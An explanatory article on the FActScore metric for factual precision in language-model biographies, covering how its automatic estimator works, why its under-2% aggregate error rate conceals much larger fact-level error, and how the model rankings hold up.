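# FActScore's automatic estimator: how it works, what its under-2% error rate means, and how it has held up

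## What FActScore measures and how the estimator computes it

FActScore measures the factual accuracy of long texts written by language models. When these models write biographies, they tend to mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Marking a whole biography right or wrong therefore loses most of the useful detail, and marking each sentence still loses a good deal. Checking each piece separately avoids this but takes time, because a biography contains about 26 to 41 pieces and a person has to look each one up. Min and colleagues had people score three language models this way, at a cost of about $4 per text, then built an automatic estimator to approximate the human scores.

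### The definition and its assumptions

An atomic fact is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The knowledge source is the collection of texts against which someone checks the facts, in the original study English Wikipedia. For a single response y,

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the knowledge source supports) ÷ (number of atomic facts in y)

and the FActScore of a model is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that the model answers. Refusals drop out. The averaging runs over responses, so a short text weighs as much as a long one. If Wikipedia supports 8 of 10 facts in one biography and 20 of 40 in another, the FActScore is 65%, the mean of 80% and 50%, although only 56% of the fifty facts have support.

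A fact counts as supported only if Wikipedia backs it up, so a true fact that Wikipedia never mentions scores zero, just like one that Wikipedia contradicts. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. This is correct and easy to confirm on Google Books, but it counted against the model because Wikipedia did not mention the book. Min and colleagues chose this rule on purpose because they doubt that there is a single global truth to check against, and prefer a source that the user of the score has picked and trusts.

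The definition rests on three assumptions:

- Whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate.
- Every fact has the same weight, so a wrong nationality costs no more than a wrong film title.
- Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

The study uses biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, though they don't meet them fully. The actor Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, and people can disagree about whether that makes him "a producer". Wikipedia's own pages differ on whether Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009. Such disagreements and conflicts would be much worse for contested or open-ended subjects, and Min and colleagues do not recommend using the score for those.

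FActScore measures precision, meaning how much of what the model wrote is supported, but not coverage. One of the paper's examples is a short biography of Mary I of England whose statements are well supported but which never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also score higher by writing less. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that the factual precision of biographies was about 94.5% when the prompt asked for 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at around 500. Min and colleagues similarly found that later facts within a single text were less accurate than earlier ones. They advise reporting the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside any FActScore.

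### The human-labelled biographies

To get scores from human annotators, Min and colleagues drew the names of 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They sampled evenly across twenty categories (five levels of fame for each of four groups of nationalities), so obscure people make up far more of the set than they would of ordinary user questions. They then prompted three subject models, the models under test, with "Tell me a bio of" followed by each name. The models were InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

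Freelance fact-checkers, who earned $15 to $25 an hour and had passed a two-hour qualification test, gave every atomic fact one of three labels. *Supported* means the fact is correct according to Wikipedia. *Not-supported* means the fact is contradicted or can't be verified. *Irrelevant* means the fact doesn't belong in the biography, usually because it depends on another fact that is false. For instance, a text about the singer Ylona Garcia listed *Maalaala Mo Kaya* among her appearances. The fact-checkers labelled the appearance Not-supported and the fact that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show Irrelevant. Other facts were Irrelevant because PerplexityAI had copied search results about the wrong subject, such as the actor William Estes in a biography of John Estes.

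Two people labelled each text in 10% of the data, and the agreement rates below come from comparing their labels. Later checks have raised doubts about some of the labels, but the estimator still has to match the three scores in the last column.

| Subject model | Atomic facts per response | Supported (%) | Not-supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Refused to answer (%) | Agreement between annotators (%) | **FActScore** |
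|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 96 | **42.5** |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 90 | **58.3** |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 88 | **71.5** |

The formula does not mention Irrelevant facts, but the table shows that they count against the model just as unsupported ones do. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, and dividing its 50.0% of supported facts by 85.8% gives 58.3%, exactly its FActScore. The 8.3% of Irrelevant facts must therefore still be in the denominator. Leaving them out would raise ChatGPT's score to roughly 65% (50.0 / 77.5) and PerplexityAI's from 71.5% to about 85%. The choice matters most for PerplexityAI because its answers include irrelevant search results.

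ChatGPT's score also varied with how well known the person was, falling from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Its overall score of 58.3% therefore depends on the mix of well-known and obscure people in the sample.

### Splitting the text and finding evidence

The estimator does the human annotators' work in two stages. It first breaks a text into atomic facts, then decides whether Wikipedia supports each one.

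In the first stage, the code that Min (2023) released with the paper splits the text into sentences, sends them to InstructGPT one at a time, and asks it to break each one into independent facts. Each prompt begins with eight worked examples. Seven are always the same, and a word-matching search picks the eighth for its similarity to the sentence. One example splits a sentence about an actor's debut in *The Moon is the Sun's Dream* (1992) into separate facts for the debut, the title being a film, and the year of release. A clean-up step then removes duplicate facts and tries to remove those with dates or numbers that the sentence does not contain.

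Human annotators started from the same InstructGPT lists and revised them, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so the generated lists were more often too fine than too coarse. The worked examples encourage fine splitting. One turns the clause that Michael Collins joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1963 into five facts, starting with the fact that he became an astronaut and adding a little more detail each time until the year is included. A single clause can therefore count as five supported facts if it is correct, or five unsupported ones if it is invented. A different splitter would change the total number of facts, which is the score's denominator. Min and colleagues nonetheless judged the generated facts close enough to the human ones to use without correction.

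The estimator then retrieves evidence from a copy of English Wikipedia dated April 1, 2023, split into passages of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A dense retriever, a model that turns texts into vectors and ranks them by similarity, compares the person's name plus the atomic fact with the passages from that person's page only and returns the best five. If the page has five or fewer passages, the evaluator model receives all of them, and the ranking affects only their order.

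Human annotators were instead told to search Wikipedia extensively and treat the default page as only a starting point. This difference can change the verdict on a fact. For example, Wikipedia's page on the newspaper *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore as a member of staff, but Arbore's own page does not mention this. A diligent annotator could find that sentence, but the retriever cannot.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

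The *evaluator model* then judges the fact. Min and colleagues tried both ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, which is Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with extra training on written instructions. They compared four methods, and the atomic fact "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" from their data shows how these differ. Wikipedia describes Oboh, an architect, as Canadian, and the human label is Not-supported.

The **no-context** method gives the evaluator model only the fact, followed by "True or False?" If the model exposes its internal scores, the estimator compares the scores for "True" and "False"; with ChatGPT, it reads the written answer. The model can rely only on its training, which may have taught it little about an architect of modest fame beyond his name. It accepted the fact about the architect's nationality, which Min and colleagues attribute to a strong association between the name and the nationality.

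**Retrieval.** This method puts the five passages into the prompt before the fact and asks the same question. This helps a lot for most facts, but here the model again answered that Oboh is Nigerian. His name may not be the only reason, because he was born in Lagos and a passage about his early life would push the model towards the same answer. In general, Min and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the language model's prior associations and to distracting passages.

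**Nonparametric probability.** This method asks no question. It hides one token of the fact at a time and estimates how likely the hidden token is, given passages from the person's page. The estimate comes from a nonparametric masked language model, which fills a gap by comparing it with the places where words actually occur in the passages. Ordinary language models choose from a fixed vocabulary and can fall back on habit. In Min's code, the probability of a hidden token is

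(summed similarity between the gap and each place where that token occurs) ÷ (summed similarity between the gap and every token in the passages)

with similarities on an exponential scale. A token that does not occur in the passages at all gets zero. The code skips very common words, averages the probabilities of the rest, and accepts the fact if the average exceeds 0.3.

With "Nigerian" hidden, the fact becomes "Samuel Oboh is ___". The closest match in the passages describes Oboh as a Canadian architect, so "Canadian" fits the gap well and "Nigerian" poorly. The method correctly rejected the fact. Its weak point is averaging, because one wrong word lowers the mean sharply in a fact of three or four content words, but a longer fact can still be accepted. For example, nine tokens at 0.5 and one at zero average 0.45.

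The last method, the **ensemble**, accepts a fact only if retrieval and nonparametric probability both accept it. In the Nigerian Oboh example, the language model answers "True", but the fact fails the nonparametric probability test, so the ensemble labels it Not-supported. Requiring both can change a verdict from Supported to Not-supported but never the reverse, so on the same facts the ensemble's score cannot exceed either component's. Whether the lower score is also more accurate depends on the subject model.

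Min and colleagues also tested a prompting method that turns the fact into a question, answers it from the passages and compares the result with the expected answer. They dropped it because it could reject supported facts, such as the fact that Oboh is an architect. The system generated a question about his job, for which the expected answer was "Architect", but it answered "Vice President". Both answers were right, because he had held such a post, but they did not match, so the system judged the fact unsupported.

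All the methods return one of two verdicts, with no equivalent of Irrelevant, so an evaluator model can use its stored knowledge that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show to credit a fact that the human score counts against the text. The code looks for "True" or "False" in ChatGPT's written answers. If both words appear, it uses the later one, although *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), a reimplementation with open models, describes it as using the first. If neither appears, it counts the fact as supported unless the answer contains "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information".

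### The released package and its length penalty

The estimator is available as a Python package, and Min recommends two of its settings. The default, the ChatGPT estimator, uses retrieval with ChatGPT as the evaluator model. The other, the LLaMA+NP estimator, is an ensemble of Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and nonparametric probability. The documentation puts OpenAI's fees at about $1 per 100 sentences, or about eight cents for a ChatGPT biography of average length, compared with $4 for human checking.

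Neither setting runs today exactly as it did in 2023, because both use text-davinci-003 to split sentences and OpenAI withdrew that model on January 4, 2024. Lage and Ostermann point out that the original LLaMA weights have also become hard to obtain. Their version lets users choose any Hugging Face model to split sentences or check facts. A recent "FActScore" may therefore come from quite different models than those Min and colleagues tested.

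The package also adds something that the definition lacks. Since precision alone rewards very short answers, the code multiplies the score of each response by a length penalty. For a response with n facts and a threshold γ (gamma), which is 10 unless the user changes it, the factor is

1 if n > γ, and exp(1 − γ/n) otherwise.

Ten facts take up roughly two sentences. The factor is still 1 at exactly ten facts, but it drops quickly below that. A response with five facts, all correct, scores 36.8% instead of 100%, which puts it below a forty-fact biography with 60% support.

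*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) includes the penalty as an optional part of its FActScore formula, also with γ = 10, but prints it as exp((1 − γ)/n). This may just be a misplaced bracket. Taken literally, the printed version is much harsher, and the penalty changes abruptly between ten facts and eleven.

| Facts in the response | Factor in Min's code | Factor as Chataigner and colleagues print it |
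|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

According to the documentation, the penalty rarely changes the order of models unless one of them consistently writes overly short answers. It can still change the scores, and refusals make this worse. Refusal detection is off by default, so a two-line apology can be split into a couple of unsupported "facts" and counted as a zero in the average, even though the definition excludes refusals.

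Anyone reporting a FActScore should therefore state whether the penalty was on, and with what γ. The package returns the score with the penalty as "score" and without it as "init_score". The results that Min and colleagues published for twelve language models are averages without the penalty, as the script for reproducing them shows. Comparing a new model with those twelve therefore requires "init_score" or a run with γ set to 0.

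## What the under-2% error rate measures

Min and colleagues judge their estimator by its *error rate*, the distance between the score it gives a subject model and the score the human annotators gave:

error rate = |estimated FActScore − human FActScore|

The error rate is the difference, in percentage points, between the annotators' average score and the estimator's. For ChatGPT, the annotators' score was 58.3% and the LLaMA+NP estimator's was 58.7%, so the error rate is 0.4. An error rate under 2% does not mean that the estimator misjudges fewer than 2% of individual facts. The published numbers imply that the two recommended estimators misjudge roughly 15% and 24% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies.

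### Results for the three subject models

The table gives each method's estimated score, with the error rate in brackets. The last column shows whether the method ranks the three subject models in the same order as the human annotators.

| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Coin flips | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) | no |
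| Inst-LLaMA, no context | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) | no |
| Inst-LLaMA with retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (**0.1**) | no |
| Nonparametric probability (NP) | 57.3 (14.8) | 72.0 (13.7) | 72.9 (1.4) | yes |
| **LLaMA+NP estimator** | 41.1 (**1.4**) | 58.7 (**0.4**) | 61.6 (9.9) | yes |
| ChatGPT, no context | 82.1 (39.6) | 90.1 (31.7) | 74.8 (3.3) | no |
| **ChatGPT estimator** | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) | yes |
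| ChatGPT with retrieval and NP | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) | yes |

No estimator stays under 2 points of error for all three subject models. The headline figure depends on using LLaMA+NP for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and a different method for PerplexityAI, where Inst-LLaMA with retrieval, nonparametric probability alone and the ChatGPT estimator all stay under 2 points. Picking the right estimator for each subject model requires human scores, which nobody has for a new model. Anyone who chooses one estimator in advance should expect errors closer to its worst result across the three models, which is 9.9 points for LLaMA+NP and 6.8 for the ChatGPT estimator. Three subject models are also too few to show how large the error can get.

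The coin flips come within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT because both human scores are near 50%. Inst-LLaMA with retrieval has larger errors on both, yet it has the lowest error rate in the table for PerplexityAI.

Both recommended estimators rank the three models in the same order as human annotators, but they distort the gaps between them. Human annotators scored PerplexityAI 13.2 points above ChatGPT. The ChatGPT estimator reduces that lead to 7.2 points, and the LLaMA+NP estimator reduces it to 2.9. The gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT grows slightly, from 15.8 points in the human scores to about 17.5 with either estimator.

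Newer evaluator models have not solved the problem. Lage and Ostermann tried four open models on the same human-labelled biographies:

| Evaluator model | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Gemma | 6.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 8.6 | 18.9 |
| Olmo | 24.6 | 20.1 | 10.9 |

None of the four keeps its error under 2 points throughout. All of them preserve the ranking but narrow PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT to between 2.9 and 7.3 points.

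### How wrong verdicts cancel

An estimator can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a fact that the human annotators marked as unsupported, which raises the score, or reject a fact that they marked as supported, which lowers it. If the estimator and the annotators judge the same list of facts, and A and R are the percentages wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected, then

error rate = |A − R|

fact-level error = A + R

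An estimator can have a lower error rate than another while misjudging more facts, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Suppose a text contains 100 facts and humans find 60 of them supported. An estimator that wrongly accepts 10 facts and wrongly rejects 10 reports 60%, so its error rate is zero despite 20 wrong verdicts. Another that wrongly accepts 8 and wrongly rejects 1 reports 67%, so its error rate is 7 percentage points, even though only 9 of its verdicts are wrong.

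This is a familiar point in quantification, the study of how to estimate the size of a class rather than label its members. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) explains that classification accuracy depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while accuracy in estimating a share depends on the difference between them. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example in which an imperfect classifier arrives at the correct total of 1,000 positives because its errors cancel out. It also warns that counting this way is unsound for any classifier that isn't consistently perfect, since whether the errors cancel depends on the data.

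The error rate sets a minimum for the share of wrong verdicts, because A + R can never be smaller than |A − R|, but it barely limits the maximum. With a human score of 58.3% and an estimate of 58.7%, anywhere from 0.4% to 83% of the verdicts could be wrong. Mistakes can also cancel between texts, so an estimator that scores one biography 20 points too high and another 20 points too low still gets their average right.

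### F1 on unsupported facts

Measuring how many verdicts were wrong requires comparing them fact by fact. Min and colleagues report one such measure in an appendix, the F1 score on unsupported facts. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the estimator's rejections that the annotators agree with) and recall (the share of the facts the annotators marked as unsupported that the estimator rejects).

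| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every fact | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Coin flips | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| Inst-LLaMA with retrieval | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Nonparametric probability | 70.0 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| **LLaMA+NP estimator** | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, no context | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| **ChatGPT estimator** | **87.5** | **80.2** | **65.8** |
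| ChatGPT with retrieval and NP | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

The ChatGPT estimator is best for every subject model, including the two for which LLaMA+NP has the lower error rate. On PerplexityAI's biographies, ChatGPT without context picks out unsupported facts about as well as coin flips do. Its error rate there is still only 3.3 points, because it accepts roughly three quarters of the facts, which is close to the share that are supported.

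Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that F1 ignores facts that a judge correctly leaves out of the target class, and that it changes with how common that class is. A judge that marks every fact as unsupported scores 71.4 on InstructGPT and 30.9 on PerplexityAI. So the ChatGPT estimator's drop from 87.5 on InstructGPT to 65.8 on PerplexityAI doesn't by itself show that its verdicts get worse, because PerplexityAI also has fewer unsupported facts to find.

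### Reconstructing the share of wrong verdicts

Min and colleagues do not report the fact-level error, but for ChatGPT as the subject model it can be calculated from their F1 results and scores. Let G be the percentage of facts that humans marked as unsupported, P the percentage that the estimator rejects, and C the percentage in both groups. Since F1 = 2C / (P + G), C = F1 × (P + G) / 2. The estimator wrongly accepts G − C percent of the facts and wrongly rejects P − C percent.

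| Per 100 facts in ChatGPT's biographies | LLaMA+NP estimator | ChatGPT estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported according to humans (G) | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Rejected by the estimator (P) | 41.3 | 34.9 |
| Correctly rejected (C) | 0.705 × 83.0 / 2 = 29.3 | 0.802 × 76.6 / 2 = 30.7 |
| Wrongly accepted (G − C) | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Wrongly rejected (P − C) | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| **Fact-level error (sum)** | **about 24** | **about 15** |
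| **Error rate (difference)** | **0.4** | **6.8** |

The two estimators wrongly accept nearly the same number of facts. LLaMA+NP has a much lower error rate because it also wrongly rejects about eight more facts per hundred than ChatGPT does, and these offset the ones it wrongly accepts. For comparison, accepting every fact would make 41.7% of verdicts wrong. The two estimators' errors are consistent with Min and colleagues' explanation that most of ChatGPT's mistakes are unsupported facts it accepts, while LLaMA+NP is not biased toward accepting or rejecting.

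The reconstruction assumes that the scores and the F1 results cover the same facts, which is only approximately true. Min and colleagues computed F1 on atomic facts that human annotators had revised, but for the error rate they appear to have given the estimator InstructGPT's unrevised facts. Their appendix describes using InstructGPT's output for the automatic evaluators, and the option in Min's code for reproducing the published results loads the machine-made lists. The error rate therefore tests the whole pipeline, including the splitting of text into facts, while F1 tests only the verdicts. A difference in splitting can add to the gap between the scores or cancel part of it.

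The row for rejecting every fact gives a partial check. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the share of unsupported facts, so that share is F1 / (2 − F1). This gives 41.1% for ChatGPT, close to the 41.7% from the human score, and 55.5% for InstructGPT, compared with 57.5%. For InstructGPT, the same calculation puts the fact-level error at roughly 20% for LLaMA+NP and 14% for the ChatGPT estimator.

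For PerplexityAI the figures are 18.3% and 28.5%, so the calculation can't be used there. A likely reason is that annotators marked whole sentences of irrelevant search results without labelling the facts in them. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contain such sentences, compared with around 1% for the other two models.

The estimator's rejection rate, P, could still differ between machine-made and human-made facts, but this would not change the fact-level error for ChatGPT much. That error equals (P + G) × (1 − F1), so if P were off by five points, the error would move by only 1.5 points for the LLaMA+NP estimator and 1 point for the ChatGPT estimator.

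### Why the best estimator depends on the subject model

Suppose an estimator accepts a fixed share a of supported facts and a fixed share b of unsupported ones. If the true score is θ (theta), its expected estimate is

aθ + b(1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show that an imperfect judge scores weak models too high and strong models too low. The estimate is right only at θ = b / (b + 1 − a), where the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

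In the reconstructed numbers for LLaMA+NP, a is 79% and b is 30%, so its mistakes balance at a true score of about 59%, close to ChatGPT's human score of 58.3%. For the ChatGPT estimator, a is 93% and b is 26%, so its mistakes balance near 79%. This fits its small error for PerplexityAI and its overestimates for the two weaker models. A low error rate can therefore mean that a subject model's true score happens to lie near the estimator's balance point.

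The same formula explains why the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI shrinks. Collot and colleagues show that a judge with fixed acceptance rates multiplies every true difference by a − b. That factor is about 0.50 for LLaMA+NP and 0.66 for the ChatGPT estimator, so a true lead of 13.2 points should shrink to 6.5 and 8.8 points, respectively. The estimated leads were even smaller, at 2.9 and 7.2 points.

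If LLaMA+NP's acceptance rates were fixed, it would have given InstructGPT a score of about 51%, but it gave 41.1%. Its acceptance rates must therefore differ between subject models, and its error for InstructGPT is so low because of that difference rather than general accuracy. Min and colleagues suspect that the best variant depends on how close a text is to human writing and how complex its language is.

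This also limits how much a correction can help. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the two rates from a human-labelled sample and solving the formula for θ. With the rates from ChatGPT's biographies, the correction would move LLaMA+NP's estimate for InstructGPT from 41.1% to about 23%, while the human score is 42.5%. A reliable correction needs human labels for the subject model, or good reason to think that its rates match those of a model with labels.

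### Where the wrong verdicts come from

Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that ChatGPT with retrieval had judged wrongly:

| Cause | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages contain no direct evidence | 70% |
| Other passages distracted the evaluator model | 17% |
| The fact makes sense only in context | 7% |
| The verdict was wrong even with the right passage | 3% |
| The human label was wrong | 3% |

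The largest group includes facts that a person can only check by reading a whole page. For example, no single passage is likely to state that an actor never appeared in a certain film, so the annotator infers it from the film's absence from the page. In the distraction cases, ChatGPT gave the right verdict when the prompt contained only the correct passage.

Thirty cases give only a rough breakdown, but they suggest that the evaluator model's errors seldom came from misreading a relevant passage. Changing the retriever didn't help, since two sizes of the dense retriever and a simple word-matching search produced F1 scores within a point of each other. Each still returned at most five passages from one page, which is a poor way to establish that something is missing.

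Min and colleagues also tried the method on summaries of natural language processing papers. They wrote ten prompts for ChatGPT, used an archive of such papers as the knowledge source, and labelled the facts themselves. The human score was 66.20% and the estimate 73.61%, an error rate of 7.41 points. They call this comparable to the results for biographies. It is close to the ChatGPT estimator's error of 6.8 points on ChatGPT's biographies, but well above the headline figure of under 2%. The test shows that the pipeline runs on other material, but ten texts are too few to establish its accuracy there.

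The estimate was again too high. Chiang and Lee found the same tendency in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) with D-FActScore, a variant for texts that mix up several people. Its automatic scores exceeded human ones by up to 8% but preserved the ranking.

### Comparing models and labelling facts

Min and colleagues write that their estimator is "not perfect in individual judgments", and in the appendix they contrast two hypothetical evaluators, one better by F1 and the other by error rate. They report aggregate accuracy first because, as in earlier work on automatic evaluation, the aim is to compare systems. They also advise users to run both variants of the estimator on any new subject model and report how well the scores correlate.

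This defence is reasonable for comparing models, because a user who only wants to know which of two models is more accurate can tolerate many wrong verdicts if they shift both scores by similar amounts. The error for PerplexityAI shows that they sometimes don't. Running both variants can expose such a case, since LLaMA+NP gives PerplexityAI 61.6% and the ChatGPT estimator gives it 72.3%, but the disagreement doesn't show which score is closer to the truth. A high correlation across many models doesn't show this either, because two sets of scores can rise and fall together while staying ten points apart.

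The defence does not extend to uses that need a correct label for each fact. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) studies whether a language model's confidence in each statement matches the chance that the statement is true. This requires a true-or-false label for every fact, which the study gets from GPT-4o using evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search. Its appendix cites FActScore's "error rate of 2%" to support the reliability of this procedure. But that figure concerns averages, in which wrongly labelling one fact true offsets wrongly labelling another false. One of the study's main measures, the Brier score, squares the difference between confidence and label for each fact separately, so these mistakes do not cancel.

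In a more relevant check in the same appendix, the researchers compared GPT's output with their own manual work on 30 samples and found an error rate of 6.4%, counting missing facts, excessive splitting and wrong verdicts. This is three times the figure they cite from FActScore, but it measures something different and comes from a stronger model with more evidence. The researchers chose the 30 samples by hand, so the 6.4% may not hold for the thousands of facts the study labels.

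## The ranking of twelve models and human writers, and how far it holds

Min and colleagues built the estimator to score models that nobody had checked by hand. They tried it on biographies of 500 people, none of them among the 183 in the human-labelled set. Twelve language models and human writers each supplied one biography per person, for a total of 6,500 texts, which were scored with both recommended estimators. Human checking would have cost $26,000, at $4 per text.

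The paper's abstract refers to 13 recent language models, but the thirteenth subject is the set of human-written biographies. Only ten of the twelve models were new, since InstructGPT and ChatGPT had already appeared in the human-labelled data. The conclusion gives the saving as $65,000, which would mean $10 per text and contradicts the rest of the paper.

### The results in 2023

The ten new models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and nine open models, whose weights anyone could download. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of Meta's LLaMA trained further on text from InstructGPT and ChatGPT respectively. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) reprints the LLaMA+NP scores for all twelve models. The last column is each score multiplied by the average number of facts, so it is approximate.

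| Subject model | Prompts answered (%) | Facts per answer | LLaMA+NP score (%) | Supported facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 84.2 | 37.0 | 60.4 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 88.2 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 36 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100.0 | 17.1 | 46.3 | 8 |
| InstructGPT | 99.8 | 27.7 | 41.7 | 12 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6 | 50.9 | 40.7 | 21 |
| Alpaca 13B | 100.0 | 16.6 | 40.3 | 7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0 | 45.6 | 36.9 | 17 |
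| Alpaca 7B | 100.0 | 17.4 | 36.5 | 6 |
| MPT Chat 7B | 88.8 | 37.3 | 27.9 | 10 |
| Oasst-pythia 12B | 100.0 | 39.7 | 20.8 | 8 |
| Dolly 12B | 100.0 | 24.6 | 17.1 | 4 |
| StableLM 7B | 66.6 | 38.0 | 16.3 | 6 |

Human-written biographies ranked first with both estimators. GPT-4 and ChatGPT followed close together, well ahead of every open model. Within the Alpaca and Vicuna families, larger models scored higher, but size explained little of the difference between families. Alpaca 7B scored more than twice as high as StableLM 7B, and Min and colleagues suggest that the base model, the training data and the training method may all have contributed. Alpaca 65B, the best open model, scored higher than InstructGPT, which had generated its training examples.

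Humans rank first, but the ranking doesn't show how accurate people would be if they wrote biographies from memory. Min and colleagues took the human biographies from DBpedia, which draws its text from Wikipedia, and then checked them against Wikipedia. The language models mostly had to rely on what they had learned in training. DBpedia had no biography for about 11% of the 500 people, and the study treats these gaps as refusals.

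### Short answers and refusals

Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B have almost the same FActScore, although a typical Vicuna biography contains about 21 supported facts and 30 unsupported ones, and a typical Alpaca biography contains about 7 and 10. The scores are close because FActScore measures only the proportion of facts that are supported. A reader who wants more information might prefer Vicuna, while one who wants to avoid false statements might prefer Alpaca.

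GPT-4 and ChatGPT had nearly equal scores, but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per answer, compared with ChatGPT's 37. Precision tends to fall as answers get longer, so GPT-4's score was the greater achievement. GPT-4 also refused less often, at 12% of prompts compared with 16%.

Refusals can also raise a score, because a model that declines to write about obscure people isn't scored on the biographies it would probably have got wrong. Vicuna 13B refused 23% of prompts and Alpaca 13B refused none. Counting each refusal as zero would lower Vicuna's score from 40.7% to about 31%, nine points below Alpaca's. That would be too harsh as a general rule, because declining to answer is often better than inventing a biography.

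### Choosing different people

The ranking could also depend on which 500 people were in the sample. Min and colleagues tested this by drawing random subsets of 40, 100 and 200 people, spread across the same twenty categories of fame and nationality. They drew 100 subsets of each size and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each model and for the human writers. The scores varied little, and the order of the twelve models and the human writers stayed the same in most cases. Scores varied less with larger subsets, and less with the LLaMA+NP estimator than with the ChatGPT estimator.

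This suggests that a small sample is enough to separate models with very different scores, but it is not enough for models with similar scores. If the scores of a model's individual biographies have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of their average is about 4 points with 40 biographies, 1.8 with 200 and 1.1 with all 500. Comparing two models on the same people removes some of this noise, but the gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT is only 0.5 points with LLaMA+NP and 1.5 with the ChatGPT estimator.

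Resampling cannot reveal a consistent bias. If an estimator scores one model's writing ten points too low, it will do so in nearly every subset, and the wrong ranking will look stable.

### What the 0.99 correlation measures

Min and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between the two estimators' scores, which is strong evidence that the estimators agree with each other. Nobody labelled the new biographies, so the scores can't be compared with human judgement. The estimators also use the same lists of atomic facts, copy of Wikipedia and retriever, so a mistake in any of these can affect both.

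A Pearson correlation also doesn't show whether one set of scores is higher overall than the other, because it measures only how closely the two sets follow a straight line. The table shows ten of the twelve models. For these, Lage and Ostermann list both original scores and the scores from OpenFActScore, their version with open models.

| Subject model | ChatGPT estimator | LLaMA+NP estimator | OpenFActScore |
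|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 30.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| MPT Chat 7B | 30.1 | 27.9 | 20.7 |
| Oasst-pythia 12B | 25.1 | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.7 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

The two original estimators differ by 13.2 points on GPT-4 but by only 1.0 on StableLM. A straight line fits their scores well all the same:

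LLaMA+NP score ≈ 2 + 0.8 × ChatGPT-estimator score

The correlation for these ten models is 0.99, the same as for the full set, but the top two models swap places. GPT-4 is ahead under the ChatGPT estimator, and ChatGPT is ahead under LLaMA+NP.

The correlation is so high partly because the scores vary widely. The ChatGPT estimator's scores run from 17% to 73%, with a standard deviation of about 19 points. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points would still leave a correlation of about 0.99 with the original scores. But errors of that size could easily reverse the order of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, or of Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT.

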